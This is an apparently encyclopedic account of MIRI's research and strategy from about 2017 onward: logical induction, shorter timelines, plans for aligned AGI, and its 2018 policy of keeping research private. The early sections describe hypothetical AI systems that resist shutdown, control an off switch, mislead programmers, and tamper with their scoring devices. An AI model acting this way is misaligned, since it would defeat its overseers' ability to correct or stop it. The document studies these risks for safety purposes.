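# How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved from private alignment research to public advocacy, 2017–2024

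## MIRI and its research before 2017

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and one of the first organisations to work on the safety of AI systems more capable than people. In the mid-2010s it was a small group of mathematicians and computer scientists who published their research. It began a new research programme in 2017, soon decided to keep the results private, and announced in 2020 that the programme had largely failed. Since 2023 it has mainly tried to persuade governments and the public that the world should stop trying to build smarter-than-human AI.

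### The alignment problem

MIRI researched alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the institute's research agenda and its reasons for expecting highly capable systems to act against human interests. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and people already use those resources. People can also switch a system off or rewrite its goal, and either would usually stop it from reaching its current goal. A sufficiently capable system with almost any goal would therefore be more likely to achieve it by taking resources from people and misleading or resisting its programmers, even if the system had no human vices such as a lust for power.

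Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and best-known researcher, often argued that even simple tasks are hard to specify safely. In *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford, Yudkowsky (2016) treated it as an open question whether someone who could write down an arbitrarily powerful agent's preferences exactly could get it to move one strawberry onto a plate safely. The abridged transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, gives the similar example of a robot told to fill a cauldron. Its utility function (the score it acts to maximise) is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. This score leaves out everything else people care about, such as whether the workshop floods. It also gives the robot no reason to stop, because the robot can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, and another bucket always raises the probability a little.

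An off switch does not obviously help. If the robot scores 1 for shutting down and 0 otherwise once someone presses a suspend button, it has a reason to control whether the button is pressed. It will press the button or provoke someone into pressing it if shutting down is the easier way to score, and keep people away from the button if filling the cauldron is easier. Researchers tried adding a correction term that made the two expected scores exactly equal. This also failed, because the correction cancels any effect that disconnecting the button has on the expected score, so the robot acts as if nobody will ever press it. Yudkowsky knew of no solution in 2016.

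Soares and Fallenstein argued that when a system is cleverer than its testers, good behaviour under test is weak evidence that it will go on behaving well, so developers cannot rely only on testing it and fixing what goes wrong. They also need to understand why it should keep behaving well. In support, Soares and Fallenstein cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution.

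Others in the field doubted that safety had to be designed in from the start. In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, debated this with three sceptics in a conversation that MIRI (2014) published. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in a system's development they can add it. Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained a vision system whose workings nobody understood. Yudkowsky was content with such a component if it only learned facts, but worried about components that choose actions or rewrite the system. He was much more pessimistic about fitting a safe architecture onto a finished system, and much of MIRI's later work makes sense only if he was right about that.

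### From speeding up AI to mathematics

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. They wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky examined this assumption and concluded that it was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, which it then called Friendly AI. From about 2006 to 2012 it put most of its effort into building a community of people who took the risks of AI seriously. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and in 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a website about clear reasoning that also became a recruiting ground. Singularity University took over the Summit in December 2012, and the institute adopted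 its present name the following month.

MIRI (2013) announced in April that it would do less public outreach and shift its research to mathematical problems in Friendly AI. It thought outreach had become less urgent because institutes at Oxford and Cambridge were taking it up with a prestige MIRI could not match. It also thought expository writing had served its purpose, and a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom would soon add to it. MIRI valued good strategic research, on how AI will develop and which interventions would help, but thought very few people could do that or philosophical research well. It believed it had an advantage in mathematics, where people could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing its worries about AI. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearing on MIRI's blog.

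Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had slightly different reasons for this direction. In the conversation that MIRI published, Yudkowsky argued that civilisation was not handling the problem, so MIRI should work on solving it. He expected the results to help a project that had taken safety seriously from the ground up, and had little hope of handing them to a careless one thirty years later. Muehlhauser also valued mathematics for its side effects, such as attracting very able people and getting a hearing in universities. MIRI kept to this direction in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), which left most outreach and strategic research to other groups and put more into the technical agenda.

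### Agent Foundations and logical induction

That agenda became known as Agent Foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would think and decide if it were part of the world it reasons about. MIRI kept a team on it until 2024. MIRI (2015) chose problems that nobody could solve even if the task were far simpler. For example, nobody knew how to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible, even with a computer the size of Jupiter. The standard brute-force method treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the environment, keeps those that fit the observations, and takes whatever actions they predict will earn the highest score. But the method can only read the score each hypothesis predicts and has no way to find carbon atoms within the hypothesis. It therefore produces a machine that maximises its score rather than the amount of diamond, by tampering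 with the scoring device if it can.

MIRI's favourite comparison for its research was with Claude Shannon's work on chess. In 1950 Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly if it had time to search every line of play. No computer has that much time, and nearly half a century passed before one beat the world champion, but without Shannon's idea a programmer would hardly have known where to start. MIRI wanted to provide a similar starting point for building systems that reason reliably.

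Its best-known result in this line concerns logical uncertainty. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduces the subject by asking for the 10^100th digit of pi. A definite calculation would produce the digit, but nobody can carry it out, so a sensible person gives each of the ten possibilities a probability of about one in ten. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of what it believes. For such a reasoner, the probability that the digit is 7 is either 0 or 1. Similarly, a programmer may have every line of a program and still not know what it will output. An AI system that plans, or reasons about its own code, faces the same problem nearly all the time.

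MIRI wanted a method for assigning probabilities to statements that nobody had yet proved or disproved. The probabilities should respect logical relations and reflect statistical regularities, such as the apparent randomness of pi's digits. As an example of a logical relation, "this program outputs 3" and "this program outputs 4" cannot both be true, so their probabilities should not add up to more than 1. Simple methods for meeting one requirement conflicted with simple methods for meeting the other. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, found a way to meet both, and in September 2016 he and four co-authors released it under the name logical induction.

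MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explains the central idea as a market in which each mathematical statement φ is a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for φ on day n, written ℙₙ(φ), is the price at which it will buy or sell that share, so ℙₙ(φ) = 0.5 means 50 cents. Proofs arrive slowly and settle the bets. The logical induction criterion is, roughly, that no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time should be able to make unlimited profits from this market while risking only a limited loss. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

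This criterion has many consequences. If the reasoner priced "the nth digit of pi is 7" at 5 cents forever, a cautious trader could keep buying shares worth 10 cents on average, and the profits would grow without limit. The criterion rules that out, so the price must eventually settle near 10 cents. It also rules out pricing "outputs 3" and "outputs 4" at 60 cents each for one program after another, because a trader could sell both shares each time, collecting $1.20 and paying out at most $1. By similar arguments, if a mathematician like Ramanujan keeps making conjectures that turn out to be true, a reasoner that meets the criterion learns to give his conjectures high probability well before it can check them. It also comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, while avoiding the paradoxes that usually arise when systems reason about themselves.

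Garrabrant and his colleagues gave an algorithm that satisfies the criterion, but it is far too slow to use, and nobody at MIRI expected to build an AI out of it. Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser in 2015, gave the fullest explanation of its purpose. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three earlier MIRI papers, two of them steps towards logical induction. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) agreed with many of their complaints. He granted that neither of those two papers was compelling on its own and that advanced AI would almost certainly not work by formal logic. He wanted a theory that would help engineers understand programs that reason about mathematics, other programs and themselves, as probability theory helps them understand programs that handle uncertain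 data.

One reviewer thought the whole approach was misdirected, because results about what a reasoner believes as its computing time grows without bound were little help in judging whether a given system is behaving sensibly now. The reviewer preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular training method's systematic overestimates of how good its options are. Soares called that a good place to focus effort, but expected the wider field to do it without MIRI. He attributed the remaining disagreement to two of his beliefs. He thought that aligning a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of how it reasons was much harder than the reviewers believed, and that basic research had a better chance than they believed of changing which kind of powerful AI came first.

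If either belief is false, logical induction is good mathematics with little bearing on safety. The result is not evidence for either belief, because it showed only that MIRI could solve a problem it had set itself, not that AI developers would use the solution. Progress was also uneven. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* rates the institute's progress from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and gives the area that includes logical uncertainty a 5 in both 2015 and 2016. The areas that include the suspend button and the strawberry got lower ratings. Error tolerance, the problem of building systems that accept correction, got a 1 in both years, though MIRI had predicted a 3 each time. Value specification, the problem of getting the right goal into the system, got a 1 in 2015 and a 2 in 2016.

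The research also had a possible downside. Soares and Fallenstein had conceded that a good theory of logical uncertainty might make it easier to design intelligent systems in general, aligned or not. They judged that it would help alignment more, and MIRI continued to publish.

MIRI was a very small organisation. Its budget was about $950,000 in 2014, $1.65 million in 2015 and $1.75 million in 2016. In the autumn of 2016 it employed seven technical researchers and hoped to grow to between 13 and 17. It took no firm view on when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, saying it could be 15 years away or 150. For 2020, Soares had set the ambitious target of a complete theory of an ideal agent that is part of its own environment.

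### A test for the decisions

MIRI has changed course several times since then, and each time it published reasons. A decision can follow logically from reasons that are false. For example, the founders' first plan was to hurry towards smarter-than-human AI, which would have been sensible if greater intelligence brought greater morality, as they mistakenly believed.

A strategy follows from MIRI's stated beliefs if those beliefs make it better than the alternatives MIRI itself listed. To compare them, write the value of a route as

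value = (chance that it works, given enough time) × (chance that there is enough time) × (difference MIRI can make) − harm

The difference MIRI can make depends on what others would do without it. Harm includes any help the work gives to people building more powerful and less safe systems. "Enough time" varies with the route, since a mathematical theory may need decades and a political agreement may not. A route can also be valuable because it gives another route more time. MIRI seldom put numbers on these quantities, so the formula is mostly useful for seeing which quantity an argument is about and which ones it leaves out. Because the chances are multiplied, a route is unlikely to succeed if any one of them is close to zero. But a route has to be compared with the alternatives, and one with a one in a hundred chance is the right choice if the rest have one in a thousand.

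MIRI's decision may follow from its stated beliefs, follow only if they are combined with a premise that MIRI did not state, or not follow because those beliefs better support another option on MIRI's own list.

The turn to mathematics in 2013 gets the middle verdict. Nearly every reason in the announcement concerns the difference MIRI could make: others were better placed to do outreach, few people could do good strategic research, and MIRI had a head start in the mathematics. These are strong reasons, but they matter little if mathematics is far less likely than outreach to make AI safer, and the announcement did not compare the two on that point. The case also needed the premise that theory worked out in advance would reach the people who eventually built the systems and change what they built. Soares defended a version of that premise three years later, in his reply to the reviewers.

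## 2017–2018: shorter timelines and a new research programme

In August 2016 MIRI decided to split its research time between Agent Foundations and a new agenda on machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. MIRI (2016) announced that Jessica Taylor, one of its researchers, would lead the new agenda. By the end of 2018 Taylor had left, the machine-learning agenda had almost stopped, and MIRI was relying mainly on another programme, which it described only in outline. The change began in early 2017, when senior staff reconsidered how soon advanced AI might arrive.

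### The April 2017 update

MIRI concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, was likely to arrive sooner than it had thought. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives several reasons. AI research had become more exciting and better funded, which would draw more talented people into it. DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory had all made AGI their stated goal, and researchers were more willing to think about it than a few years before. Groups working towards AGI also showed clearer signs of making money.

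The remaining piece of evidence was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Within a few months, programs of this kind went from losing to the weakest professionals in standard play to dominating the strongest. MIRI was impressed that existing techniques, given enough computing power, met so few obstacles in a game that depends heavily on pattern recognition, though it did not think AlphaGo contained a great new idea. MIRI therefore lowered its estimate of how many breakthroughs AI needed to reach human ability in other fields. AlphaGo was the only evidence about how hard the remaining problem was, since the rest concerned how much money and talent people were putting into it.

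MIRI's researchers did not agree on timelines (estimates of how many years remain before AGI), but on average they thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. Their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by then. MIRI published no percentages, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much the estimate changed.

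MIRI reasoned that if AGI came soon, few important new organisations would enter the field first, so its relations with existing ones mattered more. It spent less effort on the AI community at large and more on exchanging ideas with OpenAI, DeepMind and a few others. It also changed its research priorities, because shorter timelines affected which lines of work could produce results before AGI, and because an AGI built soon was more likely to resemble the machine learning of the time. MIRI had already begun both changes and now sped them up. Soares handed staff management and other administration to Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, to make more time for his own research.

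MIRI planned to spend the year exploring new safety research, which it called very preliminary and would not publish before late 2017. Soares forecast progress in each area of MIRI's existing public research, using the same 1-to-5 scale as before.

| Research area | 2015 result | 2016 result | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
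| Vingean reflection | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Naturalized induction is the problem of how a reasoner can learn about a world that contains it. Vingean reflection is reasoning about systems smarter than the reasoner, such as its own successors. The forecasts were rough. In 2016, for example, Soares had expected a 1 for Vingean reflection but recorded a 4. He based the low numbers for 2017 partly on how few hours his researchers would spend on each area, so they do not mean that he had lost confidence in the theory. But MIRI classed most of its machine-learning agenda under error tolerance and value specification, which had the weakest record, and Soares expected little from either.

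### No fire alarm

MIRI's December fundraising appeal referred readers to Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) for its new views on timing. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought AGI was too far away for useful work on alignment and wanted to wait for some sign that it was close. He argued that no sign would ever settle whether it was.

The title refers to a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In this and later versions, a student alone responded 75% of the time, and a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded 10% of the time. Yudkowsky attributed this more to fear of looking foolish than to doubt about the fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it,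 so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expected the evidence about AGI to remain open to dispute until someone built it.

Much of the essay concerns bad forecasts. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Forecasters outside the leading project know less than these men did. At a conference where eminent AI researchers were agreeing that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, two replied hesitantly. One example was Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronoun takes common sense to interpret. Programs then got 50 or 60% of them right, and the panellist was confident they would not reach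 80 or 90% in two years. A result of about 70% appeared within a few months.

He also cited a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Some estimated a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Others, chosen at random, answered a nearly identical question about every *task* instead of every occupation, and their estimate was 44 years.

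Famous misjudgements are a selective sample, and Yudkowsky granted that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right. The survey is better evidence that such forecasts rest on little knowledge, because the answers shifted by 77 years with the wording of the question. Neither the misjudgements nor the survey shows that AGI was near. Yudkowsky did take AlphaGo as a sign that existing techniques would generalise further than he had expected, whereas the chess computer Deep Blue had mostly shown that chess was easier than people thought. But he said that anyone could still argue that Go had also just turned out to be easy.

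So the essay supports starting alignment work without waiting for better forecasts, but it is much less useful for choosing what to work on. Someone who expects AGI in ten years and someone who expects it in fifty may both have good reason to begin today, but also to work on different problems.

### The December 2017 plan

MIRI (2017) explained in its fundraising appeal how it hoped research would lead to a good outcome. It worked backward from that outcome, asking what would most probably have led to each step, until it reached something people could do immediately.

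1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be, for all sentient beings, and brings it about. MIRI thought that anybody who rushed to fix one idea of that future in place would make catastrophic mistakes.
2. To avoid rushing, people need a stable period in which to improve their knowledge and judgement. They might use it to solve alignment for AI systems that act with full autonomy.
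3. Before that, somebody has to end the "acute risk period", the time during which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe.
4. Ending it requires some powerful new technology. MIRI thought several could serve.
5. The likeliest way to get such a technology soon enough is to have an AGI carry out a small set of science and engineering tasks, because MIRI expected AGI to arrive before anything else that could end the danger.
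6. That AGI has to be aligned, and should have only the abilities those tasks need, since every further ability makes alignment harder.
7. Its developers need a technical lead over everyone else, so that they can afford to spend time on safety, and a thorough understanding of how their system solves problems.
8. To have that understanding later, leading researchers must steer early towards designs that people can understand and align.

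MIRI worked on the last step. It wanted the kind of understanding that good practice in computer security aims for, where engineers build a program so that an expert can explain simply why it has no unforeseen weaknesses. AGI developers would have to explain what each part of their system was working on and how the parts interacted. They would also have to write down and check every assumption behind their case for safety, and make only changes that kept such an explanation possible. MIRI did not expect that most designs could be made this understandable later without years of delay.

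MIRI called this chain its "mainline" scenario and thought other, less likely routes deserved some effort too. On this account, a small theoretical group might matter because a lack of understandable designs would block every step above it. The value of MIRI's research also depended on all the other steps, and MIRI gave no probabilities for any of them.

### Strategically adequate projects

MIRI thought that no existing organisation met the conditions for leading such an effort. It called a project that did "strategically adequate" in one version of the appeal and "operationally adequate" in another. In November 2017 an AI researcher had asked Yudkowsky what a good project would look like, and he wrote a long answer, which MIRI published years later. Yudkowsky, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, listed these requirements:

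- **Trustworthy command.** Everyone with legal or practical control, up to the board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is.
- **Research closure.** The project can keep its ideas and code from spreading, and does so by default.
- **Operational security.** Even a major government could not quietly steal the system without an exceptional effort.
- **Commitment to the common good.** The leaders want good results for everyone and put avoiding the destruction of humanity ahead of their own plans.
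- **Alignment mindset.** A technical leader can invent deep safety measures and has the authority to impose them, and all the staff expect alignment to be extremely hard.
- **Resources.** The project is about two years ahead of anyone else.

These demands follow from how Yudkowsky expected the final stage to go. He thought a project would have a working AGI for at least a year before it could safely direct the system at even the smallest task that would stop other projects from destroying the world. During that time, anyone who obtained the code could remove the safety measures, run it at full power and cause that catastrophe. Afterwards, the project's leaders could veto any dangerous use of AGI anywhere, so their motives would matter as much as their competence.

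Yudkowsky judged that DeepMind came closest on resources. He thought it might have a chance if it sealed off part of its research, improved its security, put trustworthy people in command and somehow acquired the right mindset. OpenAI, in his view, was further behind in several respects. He thought its safety research was significantly better but would not apply to a serious AGI. He placed both organisations at the lowest level of alignment mindset.

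An outsider can check some of this. In 2017 neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had the secrecy or security Yudkowsky described, and only one company can be two years ahead of the rest. He called another dimension, alignment mindset, "the real killer". He thought that organisations without it generally could not recognise it, and that for practical purposes a project would have to get it by trusting him or Soares, with Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, as a possible exception. That makes the judgement of whether a project has it nearly impossible for anyone else to confirm or dispute.

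MIRI intended to share its insights with leading or rising developers, the same groups it considered inadequate. It saw "various ways" in which a project might become adequate, but did not describe them in the appeal, which left a gap in the plan. In 2013 Yudkowsky had little hope of handing results to a careless project, and the 2017 plan gives no reason for more hope.

### The 2017 research directions

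MIRI first described its new programme in November 2018 in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares 2018), a post which several staff wrote under Soares's name. The post gave the main themes but left out the technical details, under a new policy of keeping most results private. The ideas came from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun an earlier form of the work about three years before.

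The most ambitious aim was to find a replacement for gradient descent, the method engineers use to train today's neural networks. A network contains a very large number of adjustable numbers. Gradient descent repeatedly measures the network's error on examples and changes each number slightly to reduce that error. This works for an enormous range of tasks, but engineers choose only the task and the training procedure. They do not design the method the network ends up using, and may be unable to work it out from the numbers. MIRI wanted a technique that was as widely applicable, for some of the same reasons, but designed from the start to be transparent and alignable.

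Another theme was finding parts of thinking that people could follow *as* thinking. People could follow older AI programs this way because programmers wrote their rules and symbols by hand, but MIRI did not want to return to those programs or to ignore processing that happens below the level of explicit symbols. It also wanted to run experiments on alignment problems "deeper" than any researchers had previously put into a computer environment, though it gave no examples. Soares said the work might eventually help answer whether there is a way, without loopholes, to limit how much optimisation goes on inside an optimiser.

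MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language whose programs are built from functions much like those in mathematics. Every expression in Haskell has a type, such as "number" or "list of numbers", and the computer will not run a program whose types do not fit together. In type theory, the branch of logic behind such systems, a type can express a mathematical statement and a program of that type can serve as its proof. Haskell and type theory suited MIRI because it wanted to reason about its programs abstractly. They also gave its engineers quick and definite feedback, such as whether the code passed the type check.

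Soares said the new algorithms were not going to sort pictures of cats from other pictures "anytime soon", and that most people outside MIRI would consider the work academic. As a sign of progress, he reported that while working mainly on the new directions he had come upon a solution to the original version of an Agent Foundations problem about how agents can trust the successors they build. He said the write-up would appear soon, "or, at least, eventually". He admitted that there were few practical demonstrations and that the case for the research depended mostly on abstract arguments. Because MIRI also withheld the details, outsiders could judge the programme only by how much they trusted the people running it.

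### Deconfusion

Soares called MIRI's goal for both the new work and Agent Foundations "deconfusion", which means making a topic clear enough that people can think about it without continually talking nonsense.

Soares's main example of deconfusion was infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 equals 0. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 had been just as confused. In the nineteenth century Georg Cantor made the idea precise by defining two collections as the same size if their members can be paired one to one with none left over. Adding eight new objects to the counting numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on therefore makes the collection no larger, because the new objects can be paired with 1 to 8 and each old number *n* with *n* + 8. Subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer.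 Removing every number above 8 from the counting numbers leaves eight of them, while removing every even number leaves infinitely many. Soares understood this at twenty, without Cantor's ability, because one person's deconfusion can be taught to others.

Soares thought alignment was still at the earlier stage. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet people pursue things that were merely correlated with that in the past, and they use contraception. Similarly, gradient descent might select a system for doing well at one goal and produce one that pursues another. To prevent this, developers would need a precise understanding of what "optimisation" is and what it means to aim it at something, but Soares said he could not define either without eventually talking nonsense. He had the same difficulty with the idea of reasoning about the real world. AlphaGo seems safe partly because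 it considers only a Go board. A hunter-gatherer who believes the forest is full of spirits is clearly thinking about the world, however mistakenly, and a chess program is not, but Soares could not say exactly what the difference was.

This is a reasonable description of how some sciences began. Soares cited the example of Michael Faraday, who explored electromagnetism by intuition and filled hundreds of pages with notes before James Clerk Maxwell expressed it in a few equations. But Faraday could check his intuitions against magnets and wires. A type check or a proof shows that reasoning is consistent, but not that its concepts fit the AI systems people will build, so MIRI could become less confused about its own models and still know little about neural networks.

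### Money, staff and the mood of 2018

MIRI had more money than ever before. Its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported a $1.01 million donation from a cryptocurrency investor, its largest up to then. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI only $500,000 in 2016 because of strong reservations about its research, but now recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's December appeal drew 358 donors and raised about $2.5 million, including matching funds, which was twice its highest target.

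In that appeal, MIRI set a goal of hiring around ten researchers over two years, most of them software engineers. If it succeeded, it expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019, compared with about $1.9 million in 2017. It had planned to spend more in 2017, but too many researchers left. It now expected to quickly pass its earlier goal of 13 to 17 research staff, and thought each additional researcher would be about as useful as the last.

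Soares explained that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with a rare kind of mathematician, but that the new directions let it use strong engineers from many backgrounds. Applicants did not need a doctorate or experience in machine learning. "None of us expect this research to die soon", he wrote, and some of his colleagues hoped it might lead to a way to tackle every basic problem in aligning an AGI for limited tasks. He believed MIRI was at a rare moment in science when "the conditions are just right for humanity to substantially deconfuse itself".

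### The machine-learning agenda and the bet on an alternative

In its April update, MIRI said that AGI had become more likely to resemble present-day machine learning. Just over a year later, it was putting its greatest effort into something meant to replace the core of that approach, although it already had an agenda that seemed to fit the update better.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) had surveyed eight areas of research on how to specify the right objective for a learning system and how to avoid harm when the objective is imperfect. In a discussion under *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* (2016), a MIRI researcher explained that this agenda assumed a pessimistic scenario, in which AGI would arrive soon and be built with technology not much more principled than deep learning, the training of large neural networks. By the April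 update, MIRI considered this scenario more likely than before.

MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a written version of a talk by Taylor, describes some of the problems. Taylor looked for ways for a system to notice when its training examples left the classification of a new case ambiguous, and to ask a person instead of guessing. Other problems included judging actions whose effects people find hard to evaluate, and stating goals about the real world rather than about a reward signal.

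The agenda did not last long. *June 2017 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2017) linked to a statement about it by Taylor, who had by then stopped working on its problems. A month later, MIRI announced that Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, another of its four authors, had left. Taylor thought progress had been slow mainly because the problems were very hard. The group had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, rather than because anyone had a strong idea of how to solve them, and for some it was unclear what a mathematical solution would look like. Taylor now thought the work on ambiguous cases was probably a dead end. Other MIRI researchers occasionally returned to the agenda, but mostly did not find it tractable enough to focus on.

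This is weak evidence that such work could not succeed. Taylor spent much of the period on other things, including logical induction, and preferred theory to experiment, but the problems turned out to be poorly suited to theory alone. Within months of Taylor's departure, MIRI began hiring engineers to run experiments, and it could have assigned them to work on neural networks.

MIRI did not do so because it thought neural networks were the wrong basis for an AGI that could be aligned. Soares wrote that even after great progress in making current systems more robust, an AGI built on similar principles would be "too opaque to align in practice". MIRI had already held a version of this view in 2016, before it revised its timelines. The April update gave it a reason to hurry, but it chose its direction because of this older belief.

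If the belief is true, improving neural networks has almost no chance of making AGI safe, however much time there is, while a new foundation might have had a small chance. The bet therefore makes most sense if AGI takes longer to arrive. MIRI had just judged that somewhat less likely, but it still thought there was a good chance of having until 2035 or later.

MIRI's new research programme makes less sense in scenarios where AGI arrives sooner. A company about to build AGI with gradient descent could switch to MIRI's alternative, but Soares said MIRI was not trying to match machine learning in efficiency, speed of development or ease of use. A company that switched would fall behind its competitors unless it already had a long lead and leaders willing to use it for safety, and MIRI believed that no such project existed. Otherwise, MIRI's insights would have to help the company align the neural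 network it already had. Soares acknowledged that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, most of the potential value of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems. But the more opaque those systems are, the harder it is to apply MIRI's work to them. Soares also wrote that the easiest way to build an *alignable* AGI might likewise use methods descended from gradient descent. If so, there was a stronger case for having some of the new engineers study neural networks directly.

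The new programme therefore follows from MIRI's stated beliefs only if one also assumes that a leading developer would be willing and able to adopt a slower but more transparent method, or that lessons from transparent systems would carry over to opaque ones. MIRI had said that its plan needed an adequate project, but it never said how likely one was to appear in time.

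## 2018: keeping research private by default

In the November 2018 post that outlined its new research directions, MIRI also announced a policy that Nate Soares called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would remain "internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", and MIRI would usually release one only if it expected a specific benefit to safety. Before then, MIRI had published most of its work and held results back only when it had a reason to.

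MIRI kept some work public. In a fundraising appeal the same month, MIRI (2018) pointed to new results in Agent Foundations and a forthcoming paper on inner alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goal its developers trained it for.

Private research had begun well before the announcement. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) recalled that many of her colleagues were working on secret projects in 2017 and that she learned almost nothing about them. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills and ran workshops with MIRI.) Even before then, MIRI had worried about publishing. Soares quoted Anna Salamon, CFAR's president and a MIRI board member, who recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, although the result involved no practical engineering.

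### MIRI's reasons

Soares gave five reasons for the policy: MIRI was in a hurry, half-formed ideas are of little use to other people, explaining them takes time, sharing them might help capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer), and researchers can think more freely when they don't have to worry about that. He said he was describing how he thought about the decision, not making an argument that should persuade any rational person in his position.

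Most of MIRI's other reasons for keeping its research private were about speed. It wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction quickly, and believed its researchers would reach the important insights sooner if they spent their time only on research.

MIRI also thought outsiders would lose little. Machine-learning researchers did not use logical induction or functional decision theory, MIRI's account of how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices. Soares often met people who had read MIRI's papers but badly misunderstood why it had written them, and he concluded that they got little from his attempts to explain. He took some of the blame. He knew of no academic venue in AI where a researcher could announce, "we used to be confused about this, and now we are a little less confused", and a new insight usually sounds obvious once stated, so the papers he had written for academic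 publication did a poor job of explaining what had confused him. He preferred to wait until MIRI could state its ideas simply, as Maxwell had done for Faraday's.

Explaining unfinished ideas also takes time and attention. Soares said it was hard for people to appreciate how much effort they put into imagining others' reactions until they had spent a long time in a closed room, knowing that nobody would repeat the conversation outside. He compared working privately to the way some startup founders work in secret before they launch a product. He did not consider the gain in focus a major reason by itself to keep research private.

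Soares put more weight on the freedom to think. Many MIRI researchers knew that an insight about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, so they tended to flinch away from most new ideas, whose consequences they had not yet worked out. MIRI tried closed retreats and research rooms, where everyone understood that an idea could be shared outside only after a long and irritating process and with everyone's active support. Researchers reported that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there. Soares concluded that researchers who look only for ideas they can safely share will also shut out ideas that are probably safe, which may include most of the deep ones. Even when a fear turned out to be silly, it helped that researchers could tell their colleagues about an idea at once and consider its dangers only when somebody wanted to make it public.

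The evidence for this is thin because it consists of the participants' own impressions, and Soares did not compare what people produced in closed rooms with what they produced elsewhere. A brainstorming session can produce a wider range of ideas without producing better ones. There is some support for the underlying problem, though, from a reply to Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, which shared the announcement on LessWrong. David Manheim wrote that people in biosecurity face something similar. They avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain threats because doing so might give somebody ideas, and Manheim found that keeping thought and conversation apart in this way had a real drawback.

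### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Logical induction and similar results seem far from any working AI system, so the fear of helping capabilities research needs more explanation. Soares explained it with two comparisons, one to a discovery that is safe to publish and one to a discovery that may not be.

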